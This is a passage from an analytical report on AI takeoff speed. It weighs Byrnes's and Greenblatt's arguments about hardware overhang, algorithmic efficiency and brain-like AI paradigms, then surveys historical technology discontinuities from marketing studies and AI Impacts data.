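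All of these figures assume a human lifetime is the right unit. One commenter objects that evolution drew on far more data than any single person sees, and asks why the compute required shouldn't be closer to what evolution used. The commenter who supplied the lifetime figure gives this possibility some weight, but less than the lifetime figure, because evolution seems extremely inefficient. Byrnes thinks evolution's contribution to the learning algorithm consists of settings and wiring that a small team could find by trial and error. If he is wrong, developers would have to repeat some of evolution's search, and the overhang could disappear.

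### What the algorithm would have to be like

Spare chips help a challenger only if it gets better with more compute. In comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human Go-playing skill for every tenfold increase in compute. By his measure, strongly superhuman play is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled human. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when systems match the best people.

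An overhang of 1,700 is a little over three tenfold steps. At AlphaZero's rate, it would add between 6 and 13 standard deviations, enough to take a challenger from skilled to strongly superhuman. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold step, it would add about four, which isn't quite enough to do that. These figures are rough, because a standard deviation of Go skill is an odd unit for scientific or business ability, but they show that a large overhang needn't produce an equally large lead.

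The training also has to run in parallel. The cluster described above could in theory perform 3 × 10^23 operations in an hour and a half, but only if thousands of chips could work on the same mind at once. Later lessons may depend on earlier ones, which would limit how much of the training can run in parallel. Byrnes expects training from "birth" to adult level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, which is roughly 500 times faster than a human childhood. He thinks developers would find the necessary speed-ups early, since nobody would choose to wait a year for a result if a few months' work could make training much faster.

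Memory is a more serious problem for the single gaming card, which has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, despite its 100 trillion synapses. The card can read that much from its memory a hundred times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which wouldn't fit on the card, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also came to think that learning requires spare capacity, because a mind has to keep track of many unlikely guesses in case one proves right.

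His critics think the problem is worse. One calculates that moving data for 10^14 synapses would take about a hundred such cards. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who read a draft of the essay, thinks training would need around 1,000 graphics processors, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Another commenter assumes one byte per connection and gets 68 terabytes, which would fill nearly 3,000 gaming cards. Even 3,000 cards would be an ordinary purchase for a large AI company, so limited memory weakens Byrnes's "basement" scenario more than the case for an overhang.

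Data that takes a long time to collect could matter more. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its developers could generate games as fast as their chips allowed. Nobody has a simulator that shows whether a new company would succeed or a drug would work. A thousand copies of an AI could collect nineteen years of experience in a week, but each would have only its first week in the job and wouldn't learn what nineteen consecutive years teach. Byrnes answers that an AGI needn't know everything when it leaves training. It could spend a day reading about a new subject and experimenting, which at its speed would be months or years of study. That works well for cryptocurrency, his example, but much less well for anything that requires waiting for a clinical trial.

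### A wasteful first version

The arithmetic so far assumes that the first working version is about as efficient as the brain. Greenblatt expects it to be much less efficient. He imagines early systems that need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already doing better than people at some specific tasks. On the commenter's figure, that would be 3 × 10^26 operations, more than half of the run that xAI used for Grok 4, so the overhang would shrink from a factor of 1,700 to 1.7.

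This is the hardware-limited case that Shulman and Sandberg described. The first version uses most of the hardware its builders can afford, and it improves as they find more chips or make the algorithm more efficient. If the algorithm's efficiency rose tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for LLMs, it would take three years to reach the brain's level. Greenblatt thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

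Byrnes doubts that the first human-level AI will need one of the world's biggest clusters, because researchers experiment far more on small ones. A start-up or university group might find an algorithm that improves unusually fast with compute, and bring it to human level on the machines it already has. Improving the algorithm could be easier than making it run well on a giant cluster and persuading somebody to pay for one.

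But his own estimate gives little reason to expect the first version to be efficient. The 75 per cent figure applies to an algorithm that people have spent about three years refining after its discovery became widely known. Of the ways he lists that he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force.

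Greenblatt's forecast has a weak point too, the funding problem Yudkowsky raised. Somebody has to risk a very large cluster on a method that doesn't yet work well. If no LLM company tries the method while it is still inefficient, small teams could keep improving it cheaply for years. Its first large training run would then come after most of the thousandfold efficiency gain, with nearly all of the overhang still available.

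## How much work separates a promising method from a dominant one?

Small teams can develop a new method and overtake the incumbent unnoticed only if the method uses little compute and the work doesn't take too many people too long. If thousands of researchers had to spend ten years turning a first impressive result into a superior system, rivals and governments would notice, however few chips the work used.

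In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive version of a brain-like AI from superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The upper end is equivalent to fifteen researchers working for two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario built around LLMs, where he says the same gap takes millions of person-years.

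Byrnes estimates the gap at zero to two years. Zero would mean that one training run passed both points, perhaps in the same week.

### A late starting line

These numbers depend on Byrnes's starting point, which is when a method becomes clearly relevant to AGI. By that he means that many people see it as a route to AGI in the very near future, or that it does impressive intellectual work. He compares the stage before that to probabilistic programming today. Probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, has enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, but most people ignore it. He thinks most of the work comes before the starting point, and that researchers have been doing it for decades.

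Byrnes expects a brain-like AI system to become useful late because of how it would learn. LLMs became useful quickly because they get nearly all their ability by imitating human text, but he thinks existing human knowledge limits what they can learn this way. A brain-like system would instead have to learn from scratch. A person who hears something she doesn't understand will usually say "huh?" rather than repeat it, and children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would prevent superintelligence but still let such a system use language or do work that LLMs can't. Once it could do those things, its developers could make it larger, faster and more curious, and let its copies share what they learn.

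A new method attracts attention only when it does something LLMs can't, so as LLMs improve, it has to be more capable before it gets noticed. That makes it more plausible that only a few person-years of work then remain before it becomes dominant. It also makes the jump in capability smaller, because the frontier is closer to superintelligence when the new method passes it.

Byrnes's figure is also low because he expects one kind of work to disappear. To get an LLM to run a restaurant, he says, people imagine collecting emails and files from successful owners, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A human owner just learns the job, and he expects a single AGI design to do the same. Greenblatt agrees there is a difference but doubts it affects the speed of progress much, since capable AIs could design such training for themselves. Byrnes accepts this only if the work is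 always quick, cheap and possible, which it won't be where suitable data doesn't exist.

### Would anyone sell the early versions?

The continuity argument depends on somebody offering a version barely better than the incumbent. Byrnes expects that nobody will. If training costs little, developers have no urgent need for revenue to buy chips. With plenty of easy improvements available, engineers could spend their time making the model much better instead of preparing it for customers. He doubts that developers will use the system much, even internally, before it becomes superintelligent. In that case the challenger would enter far above the frontier, even if its early versions were poor.

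This argument depends on the low compute estimate. If the first good version needs one of the world's largest clusters, its builders will need investors, who will want products or at least demonstrations. High costs would slow the research, but they would also give developers a reason to show people the intermediate versions.

### Greenblatt's weaker versions

Greenblatt, in his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a weaker version of any powerful new paradigm to come first. He doesn't accept that a simple core leads to quick development. He estimates that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch.

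He would make the weak versions useful by adding imitation, which he says almost any paradigm allows. Human brains don't imitate the way LLMs do, but a modified brain-like algorithm would probably perform better after 10^26 operations of imitation training on the best available data. Developers who wanted early results would add this training, and the method would become useful sooner and at a lower level of ability.

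Byrnes replies by imagining a module in Alice's brain that makes her say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He thinks it would hinder her understanding. Being able to predict what Bob would say would help her, but he doesn't count that as imitation. He adds that a hybrid no better than an LLM wouldn't be evidence against his estimate, which covers only the work that remains once a system does impressive things that LLMs can't.

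Greenblatt has the stronger argument here. He only needs developers to find some way to benefit from human data, and Alice's module is one crude way to add imitation. DeepMind did this with the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games. Greenblatt guesses, from circumstantial evidence, that it gained less skill per tenfold increase in compute as it passed through the human range than its self-taught successor did. But Byrnes's last point still limits what we can learn from a hybrid. If imitation carries the new method only as far as LLMs have already gone, its smooth progress will end just where Byrnes's estimate begins.

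### Through the human range at Go

Byrnes uses AlphaZero as his model for how a promising method becomes dominant. He says it took a lot of work to get such a system to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it strongly superhuman.

Greenblatt measures that last stretch in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a population is spread. He supposes that there are between 100,000 and a million Go players. A skilled player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the median and the best human about 4.5. He sets "strongly superhuman" at 3 above the best human, or 7.5 above the median, which is 5.5 above a skilled player. If each tenfold increase in compute adds r standard deviations,

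extra compute needed = 10^(5.5/r)

Greenblatt gives a range of 2 to 4 for AlphaZero. A value of 2 implies about 560 times as much compute, and a value of 4 implies about 24 times. He states the result as roughly 30 to 300 times.

Greenblatt bases r partly on a training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, its rating rose from about 2400, the level of roughly the thousandth-best human, to about 4000, somewhat above the best. Total compute grew 2.7-fold over that period and the rating rose by about 1.9 standard deviations, or a little over 4 per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt warns that comparing two moments in one run can make progress look misleadingly fast, because developers make smaller adjustments to the network as a run goes on, which improves the later results, and because the network may not be the best size for each stage. The final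 AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach both ratings.

The table shows how much more compute the same climb needs at 1.2, his lower rate for AI in general. Its last two columns assume that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, the rates given earlier for LLMs.

| Standard deviations gained per tenfold compute | Compute needed to gain 5.5 | Years if only compute grows | Years if compute and efficiency both grow |
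|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 560 times | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 6.6 | 2.7 |

With a large enough hardware overhang, developers could skip the wait and buy the extra compute at once.

Both men can cite Go as evidence. AlphaGo Zero went from strong professional play to better than the best human in 25 hours, without any new inventions. But Greenblatt points out that the fields of computer Go and chess took many years to get through the human range, with help from imitation and hand-written rules. The difference is that AlphaGo Zero's designers had finished their design before the run began. A new paradigm would improve as fast as AlphaGo Zero only if its first impressive version were also a nearly finished design.

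Byrnes suggested that LLMs might correspond to the older Go programs, and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answered that, in this analogy, LLMs would first automate a substantial share of human work. A new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two using vast computing resources, which is very different from a small group in a basement surprising everyone.

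### Twenty missing parts

The main reason to expect a new paradigm to start out unfinished comes from evolution. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter argues that evolution keeps only small changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. The commenter supposes there are 20, which the genome could easily hold, and thinks the varied layers of the cortex look complex enough to contain at least six. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled person, and each remaining innovation could be hard to find.

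Suppose that each of the 20 parts halves the compute the system needs. A version with ten parts would need about a thousand times (2^10) as much compute as the finished one. That happens to match the inefficiency Greenblatt imagines for early systems. If researchers found a new part every three months, the last ten would take two and a half years, slightly longer than Byrnes allows.

The commenter concedes that the parts needn't be equally valuable. In the example, one part might reduce the compute a thousandfold while each of the other 19 reduced it by a factor of about 1.4. The total saving would be the same, but one discovery would account for half of it, counted in tenfold steps. If researchers found that part last, the compute required would fall a thousandfold at once.

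Engineers don't have to add the parts in evolution's order either, so they may get nothing useful until the last part is in place, like someone copying a steam engine piece by piece. The person who made this reply adds that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. Getting from rats to humans by evolution required extra blood vessels and protection against brain cancer, whereas a researcher could change one number and buy more chips.

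This reply works best against people who reconstruct a brain from its anatomy. Most AI researchers start with a program that runs, try a change, and keep it if the results improve, which is also a local search. They are therefore less likely than the steam-engine copier to assemble 19 useless parts. But they judge changes by today's tests, and a part that helps a simple animal survive may not raise a program's test scores.

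Byrnes doesn't think evolution counts against his claim. He agrees that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but says the two stages could be 30 person-years of work apart. On his view, a system that lacks an essential part won't impress anybody, so he wouldn't start counting the remaining work yet. The commenter's expensive AGI is a counterexample because it does impressive things while lacking several parts, and its developers would still have years of work to do.

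### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes asks people who expect a gradual climb to name the ingredient that would make it gradual. Greater size, higher speed and easy copying can't all be slow to arrive. Without the missing ingredient, the method would have to do impressive things yet fall short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He doesn't see what that ingredient could be. If researchers got stuck after they understood the brain in outline, they could consult some 100,000 papers on its details.

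Greenblatt imagines an early system that matches top experts but uses compute inefficiently. Its builders would have to wait for more chips or a better algorithm before they could run a much larger version or a great many copies. This scenario meets the first two conditions of the challenge. Greenblatt thinks it possible but unlikely that the builders could quickly fix the inefficiency by drawing on the neuroscience literature.

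The commenter who proposed the 20 parts also suggests that progress could slow near human ability. Imitation may level off there because it runs out of human examples, and a system that learns from people more loosely, by reading and asking questions, could slow down for some of the same reasons. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it could always play another game. A scientific AI that had absorbed what people know would have to run its own experiments, which could take a long time even if it were brilliant.

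Efficiency is the better answer to the challenge because a system could be expensive in every field, not only those where experiments are slow. But this answer works only if efficiency takes years to improve, and the history of LLMs is the obvious evidence of how long that takes.

### What the LLM record shows

When Greenblatt argued that algorithmic progress would take a while, Byrnes asked him what such progress had consisted of for LLMs. Byrnes published his own answer in February 2026 as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks the transformer was a major advance, but that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, or about 30 per cent a year. He attributes a factor of up to three to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes combined, and perhaps two to other tricks, which multiply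 to at most about nine.

Much larger estimates exist, but they combine the effect of new algorithms with the effect of scale. Gundlach and colleagues began with an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale tests of individual innovations explained less than a factor of ten, and they estimate that untested innovations explain less than another factor of ten. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the research, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more as training compute grows. Byrnes supposes, as an example, that the transformer is N times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. The usual method of measurement would then report an extra tenfold gain over those years even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

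Better data explains some of the rest, as Beren Millidge, whose work on the cortex came up earlier, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Byrnes tries to separate these contributions for nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600 times. Byrnes suggests that this could be made up of

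6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He checked only that such a split was plausible. If it is roughly right, a learner that didn't depend on curated text would gain much less from the kind of work that improved LLMs.

Byrnes concludes that people who try something in machine learning usually get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and do so quickly. He associates this view with Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and non-AI software of 2017, could plausibly have nearly matched that year's best systems in three years. That is 60 person-years of work, only twice Byrnes's upper figure of 30 person-years.

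The best-known defender of gradual progress made an estimate that helps Byrnes's case, but a small estimate of the research needed is consistent with both of their forecasts. If ideas come quickly, hardware and data limit the pace of progress. Progress will then be gradual while hardware is scarce, and could be sudden if a new method arrives when the hardware for it is already abundant.

Other readers think Byrnes's figure is too low. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists more than a dozen techniques used by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. One is a training method called Muon, which the commenter credits with a factor of two. The commenter also points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 and matched them on a common test. Byrnes answers that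 Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the difference. Another objection is that small experiments may miss gains that appear only in large models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives far higher rates. It estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. One calculation gave about sixtyfold a year and another sixteenfold. The author expects about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to two-hundredfold. These estimates include improvements in data and post-training as well as the core algorithm, and may partly reflect developers tuning later models more closely to the tests.

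Greenblatt's thousandfold inefficiency would disappear in about 2.3 years at twentyfold improvement a year, three years at Epoch AI's tenfold, and about 26 years at Byrnes's 30 per cent. Byrnes takes slow improvement as a sign that LLM developers had little left to gain, although the slowest rate would appear to favour a gradual climb. Slow improvement could equally mean that large gains remain but are hard to find. The rate alone can't show which is true, because it doesn't measure how much improvement is still possible.

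Measuring efficiency also leaves out much of the work that made LLMs dominant. Byrnes agrees that training from human feedback, long chains of reasoning and tool use are important, but he puts them in a separate category because he doesn't think a compute multiplier can describe them. Other techniques let models handle much longer texts. Developers had to do all of this to turn a promising text predictor into a product, and it counts towards the person-years whether or not it saved compute.

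Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would need less of this work, because it wouldn't depend on training data and would need so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster. Testing wouldn't be so fast if his compute estimate is badly wrong. LLM developers trained models of the wrong size for the available data until 2022, partly because finding the mistake took a series of very large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of scale on past gains as weak evidence against extrapolating from past algorithmic progress. If a new paradigm's improvements also showed up only at large scale, a small team might finish the necessary thinking in just 30 person-years but wait a long time for a cluster large enough to test its ideas.

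### What evidence could settle

Researchers could largely settle the dispute about LLM history by repeating the tests of individual innovations on much larger models. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, but Greenblatt notes that most of it is proprietary and that outsiders understand progress since GPT-3 poorly. Even a complete history would settle only part of the argument, because Byrnes himself doesn't consider the comparison with LLMs very strong evidence for how another paradigm would develop.

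The disagreement about imitation is easier to test. Researchers could take a system that learns from scratch, give one version human examples, and measure whether that version becomes useful earlier and improves more gradually. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also suggested scaling up a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which AI agents with no human text came to exchange symbols with interpretable meanings. Byrnes replied that those agents had almost nothing in common with LLMs. That is fair, but he uses the development of a full grammar to illustrate how differently the brain learns. If similar agents developed one, it would suggest that known methods can already do this.

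Greenblatt thinks the money invested in AI so far should shift the odds by a factor of about two towards a slower takeoff, because a gradual takeoff implied massive investment before AI became extremely powerful, while the basement scenario implied almost nothing about investment. Most of that money went to LLMs, however, so it is better evidence of how the incumbent grew than of how a successor would.

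Nobody can yet count the missing parts of an undiscovered algorithm or say whether one of them matters more than the rest. Byrnes's theory also predicts that the method will look unimpressive until its development is nearly complete, so years without a striking result wouldn't refute it. Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He thinks a smaller leap is more likely, giving about a 10 per cent chance that a new paradigm or a sudden algorithmic advance will bring at least two years of AI progress at once before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 per cent that this will happen at some point before AI becomes vastly superhuman.

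## Where did new technologies outside AI start?

Greenblatt's percentages are judgements about an event with no exact precedent. The history of other technologies offers some evidence, and Shulman relied on it when he argued that progress rarely comes in a few enormous advances. Marketing scholars have counted how many new technologies were worse than the best existing one when they went on sale, and AI Impacts has measured how far some new technologies exceeded past trends.

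### The picture from business schools

Many managers expect a new technology to perform worse than the old one at first. Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, trace this expectation to two theories. One is Richard Foster's, who suggested in 1986 that technologies improve along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they mature. In his account, a successor starts low on its own curve, passes the old technology once, and stays above it.

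Clayton Christensen's 1997 theory of disruption explains who would buy the successor while it is still worse. For example, makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution, while the first flat LCD screens offered compactness. In Christensen's account, a few customers who care most about compactness keep such a newcomer in business while its resolution improves. Once the resolution is good enough for everyone else, they switch because the newcomer is also smaller. It never has to beat the incumbent on resolution, because by then the incumbent offers more than most people need. By the same logic, an AI challenger could displace LLMs while still scoring below them on the usual tests.

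Critics argued that the theory of disruptive innovation was circular, because people tend to call a technology disruptive only after it has disrupted something. Christensen (2018) argued that many people still misunderstood the theory's core concepts.

### Seventeen below, nineteen above

Sood and Tellis tested the theory with definitions that don't depend on what later happened to the technology. For each market, they chose a primary measure of performance, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They called an entry a lower attack if the new technology performed worse on that measure than the best existing technology at the time, and an upper attack if it performed better. In the terms this report uses for AI, a lower attack is an entry point below the frontier.

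They counted a technology as new only if it worked on a different scientific principle, so LEDs qualified but compact fluorescent bulbs, a new design within an old technology, did not. They dated each technology's entry from its first commercial product, even if scientists had known the principle for decades. Their sample was all 36 such technologies that companies had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They followed these technologies for an average of 50 years.

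The table converts their percentages into numbers of technologies.

| | Lower attack | Upper attack |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 17 | 19 |
| Introduced by a firm new to the market | 8 | 11 |
| More expensive at entry than the leading technology | 15 | 17 |

Newcomers started ahead of the frontier slightly more often than behind it, so the conventional view would have predicted the entry point about as well as a coin toss. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because the 36 technologies include the first in each market, which has no predecessor in the sample. For example, Sood and Tellis classify the incandescent lamp as a lower attack, meaning that it entered below the frontier, although it is the oldest of their five kinds of electric light. Without these first technologies, between 10 and 16 of the remaining 29 entered below.

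These results are more compatible with the continuity argument than they appear. The data exclude poor prototypes that stayed in the laboratory. A 1 per cent lead also counts the same as a tenfold lead, and if the continuity argument is right, many leads should be narrow.

Companies could find paying customers for products that were behind on both performance and price. Seventeen technologies were lower attacks, meaning that they went on sale while they were worse than the leader, and 15 of those also cost more. Part of the explanation is Christensen's, that new technologies almost always offered something the old ones didn't, such as the large screens of plasma displays. Sood and Tellis also repeated their analysis of printers using resolution per dollar, and four of the five printing technologies entered below the leader on that measure.

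### What happened after a low start

Most technologies that started behind the dominant technology did not overtake it. Sood and Tellis use "technology disruption" to mean that a new technology overtakes the dominant one on the primary measure. Only six of the 17 lower attacks, in which the new technology started behind, led to disruption. Lower attacks by firms new to the market caused just 8 per cent of all technology disruptions, although such cases made the theory famous.

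The 8 per cent figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the established companies that introduced more than half of the lower attacks. It also measures performance, whereas Christensen was more interested in which companies survive. Sood and Tellis's percentages imply that eight technologies displaced a leading company, and that five of those eight had entered below the frontier. In their statistical model, which controls for price, speed of improvement and other factors, a lower attack still makes displacement less likely.

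Some of the laggards also needed more time than the study covered. The lighting data end in 2000, when LEDs had been on sale for almost thirty years without taking the lead. They have since become the ordinary household bulb.

Overtaking wasn't always final either. Sood and Tellis found four cases in which the lead changed more than once, two in lighting and two in computer memory. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and lost the lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead. An overtaken technology can also survive in a niche, as dot-matrix printers did. In the American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James conclude from such coexistence that managers don't have to make a stark choice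 between old and new.

Technologies also improve unevenly, as the lamps did. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, modelled the progress of 25 technologies as steps separated by waits of varying length. Their model predicted performance better than smooth curves such as Moore's law, the rule that the density of computer chips doubles at regular intervals. Technologies with long average waits also tended to take large steps. This makes challengers hard to foresee, since a method that hasn't improved for ten years may never improve again or may be due for a large step. It also weakens the assumption that someone will always offer a version only slightly better than the incumbent.

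A new technology may fail to spread even if it starts with a clear lead in performance. Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner studied ten technologies for printing circuits onto computer chips, introduced over forty years. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that all ten outperformed the existing technology when they arrived, but some never spread. One was three or four times better but lacked a component that its users needed. Industry plans typically expected a new technology to reach the mainstream in three to five years, but it often took twice as long.

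A new AI method could have the same trouble if it needed chips or software tools that nobody made yet. It would then outperform the incumbent in a research paper but lag behind it in any data centre. The incumbent could also improve while people developed those chips or tools, as petrol engines did while electric cars lacked charging stations.

### How large were the leaps?

Sood and Tellis's counts don't reveal how far ahead the upper attacks started. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, provides better evidence on that. A discontinuity, in its definition, is abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the past trend. The researchers measure it by how many years early the progress came:

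discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. Five years later, somebody reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the past trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new value.

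Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarises the results for 37 trends. Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
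- nuclear weapons
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Five more events produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. The investigation's main page lists 38 trends and 63 events. Its event total is higher mainly because it includes 48 further events whose past trends were too unclear for Grace to call the jump robust.

Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, or 32 per cent, contained a large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that a typical technology will have one, because the researchers looked for suspected cases and asked other people to suggest more.

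Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer base rate by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 12 had made a big jump. He assumed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves four, and estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that a technology will ever have a large, robust discontinuity. For those that do, he put the chance at about 1 per cent a year. He then raised the 10 per cent to about 30 for AI, but admitted he had no principled way to make that adjustment. These estimates depend heavily on one person's quick judgements. They support Shulman's view that leaps are uncommon, but they are too high to rule one out.

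### Where the leaps came

Some of the largest jumps came on measures that few people were trying to improve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought building a ship that large was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air (the previous record was about one mile), but the gun was inaccurate and its shells carried a small payload. Grace thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

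Grace's broader comparison also supports Christiano, who predicts smooth progress only where people are working hard on the thing being measured. Trends in the features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. But Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question, and her categories were loose.

The choice of measure matters as much here as it does for AI. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. Ships took more than a week, so for a short message the cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship.

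The *Great Eastern* shows that the choice of trend matters too. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and its lead over a curve that fits their growth was only 11 to 13 years.

A new family of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, overtook the old one. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen slowly since 1911, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about 30 kelvin. This was about 26 years ahead of the trend, though Grace thinks the ceramic surprised people more for theoretical reasons than for its temperature. The following year a related ceramic worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising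 by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

The new family thus started moderately ahead and pulled far ahead within a year, which is close to the pattern Yudkowsky allowed for. Such changes in the rate of progress often coincide with discontinuities. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace warns that this was a quick observation.

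### Aeroplanes, missiles and the width of an ocean

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours. They averaged around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts measures the jump as 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Aeroplanes got faster steadily, but for years they lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so those years of improvement showed up in the transatlantic speed record all at once. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 reached about 30 miles an hour, which liners matched only around 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been some six years ahead of ships, too small a lead for AI Impacts to count. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

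AI Impacts' figures imply that the record speed of ships was rising by about a fifth of a knot a year, while aeroplanes gained about five knots a year between 1903 and 1919. In the two-line model, each year of waiting therefore added more than twenty years to the eventual jump. The airspeed record rose gradually. Between 1903 and 1976 it had only one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, in 1956.

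The missile's leap followed from the physics of its flight. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its journey, so it must leave fast enough to coast to its target. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, and launch at 45 degrees, where the required launch speed is lowest, then

average speed over the ground = √(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and R is the distance. For 1,600 miles, or about 2.6 million metres, this gives 3,600 metres a second, or about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of possible military deliveries before the missile managed 288 knots.

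A missile can't cross an ocean slowly, as an aeroplane can, so the first one to cross had to break the speed record by an enormous margin. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, and the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. The missile is a real example of what Yudkowsky's argument requires, a technology with no version that only slightly beats the incumbent.

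It still had predecessors. German V-2 rockets had set altitude records in the 1940s, and Grace argues that anyone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and the speed they needed to reach another continent was simple to calculate. People who tracked only the fastest way across the Atlantic would have had no warning.

### Nuclear weapons

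Over about a thousand years, the best explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

The leap to nuclear weapons, like the aeroplane's, involved a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Grace adds that by the time physicists realised such a weapon was possible, it was already worth developing on a vast scale. Governments therefore didn't spend a long period knowing about the idea but finding it too weak or too expensive to pursue. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project.

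Nuclear weapons are the closest historical match to a hardware overhang, because a government could exploit the discovery at full scale soon after physicists made it. But the overhang argument relies on cheap computing, and the first nuclear weapons took a huge government project. AI Impacts also found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak.

### What carries over to AI

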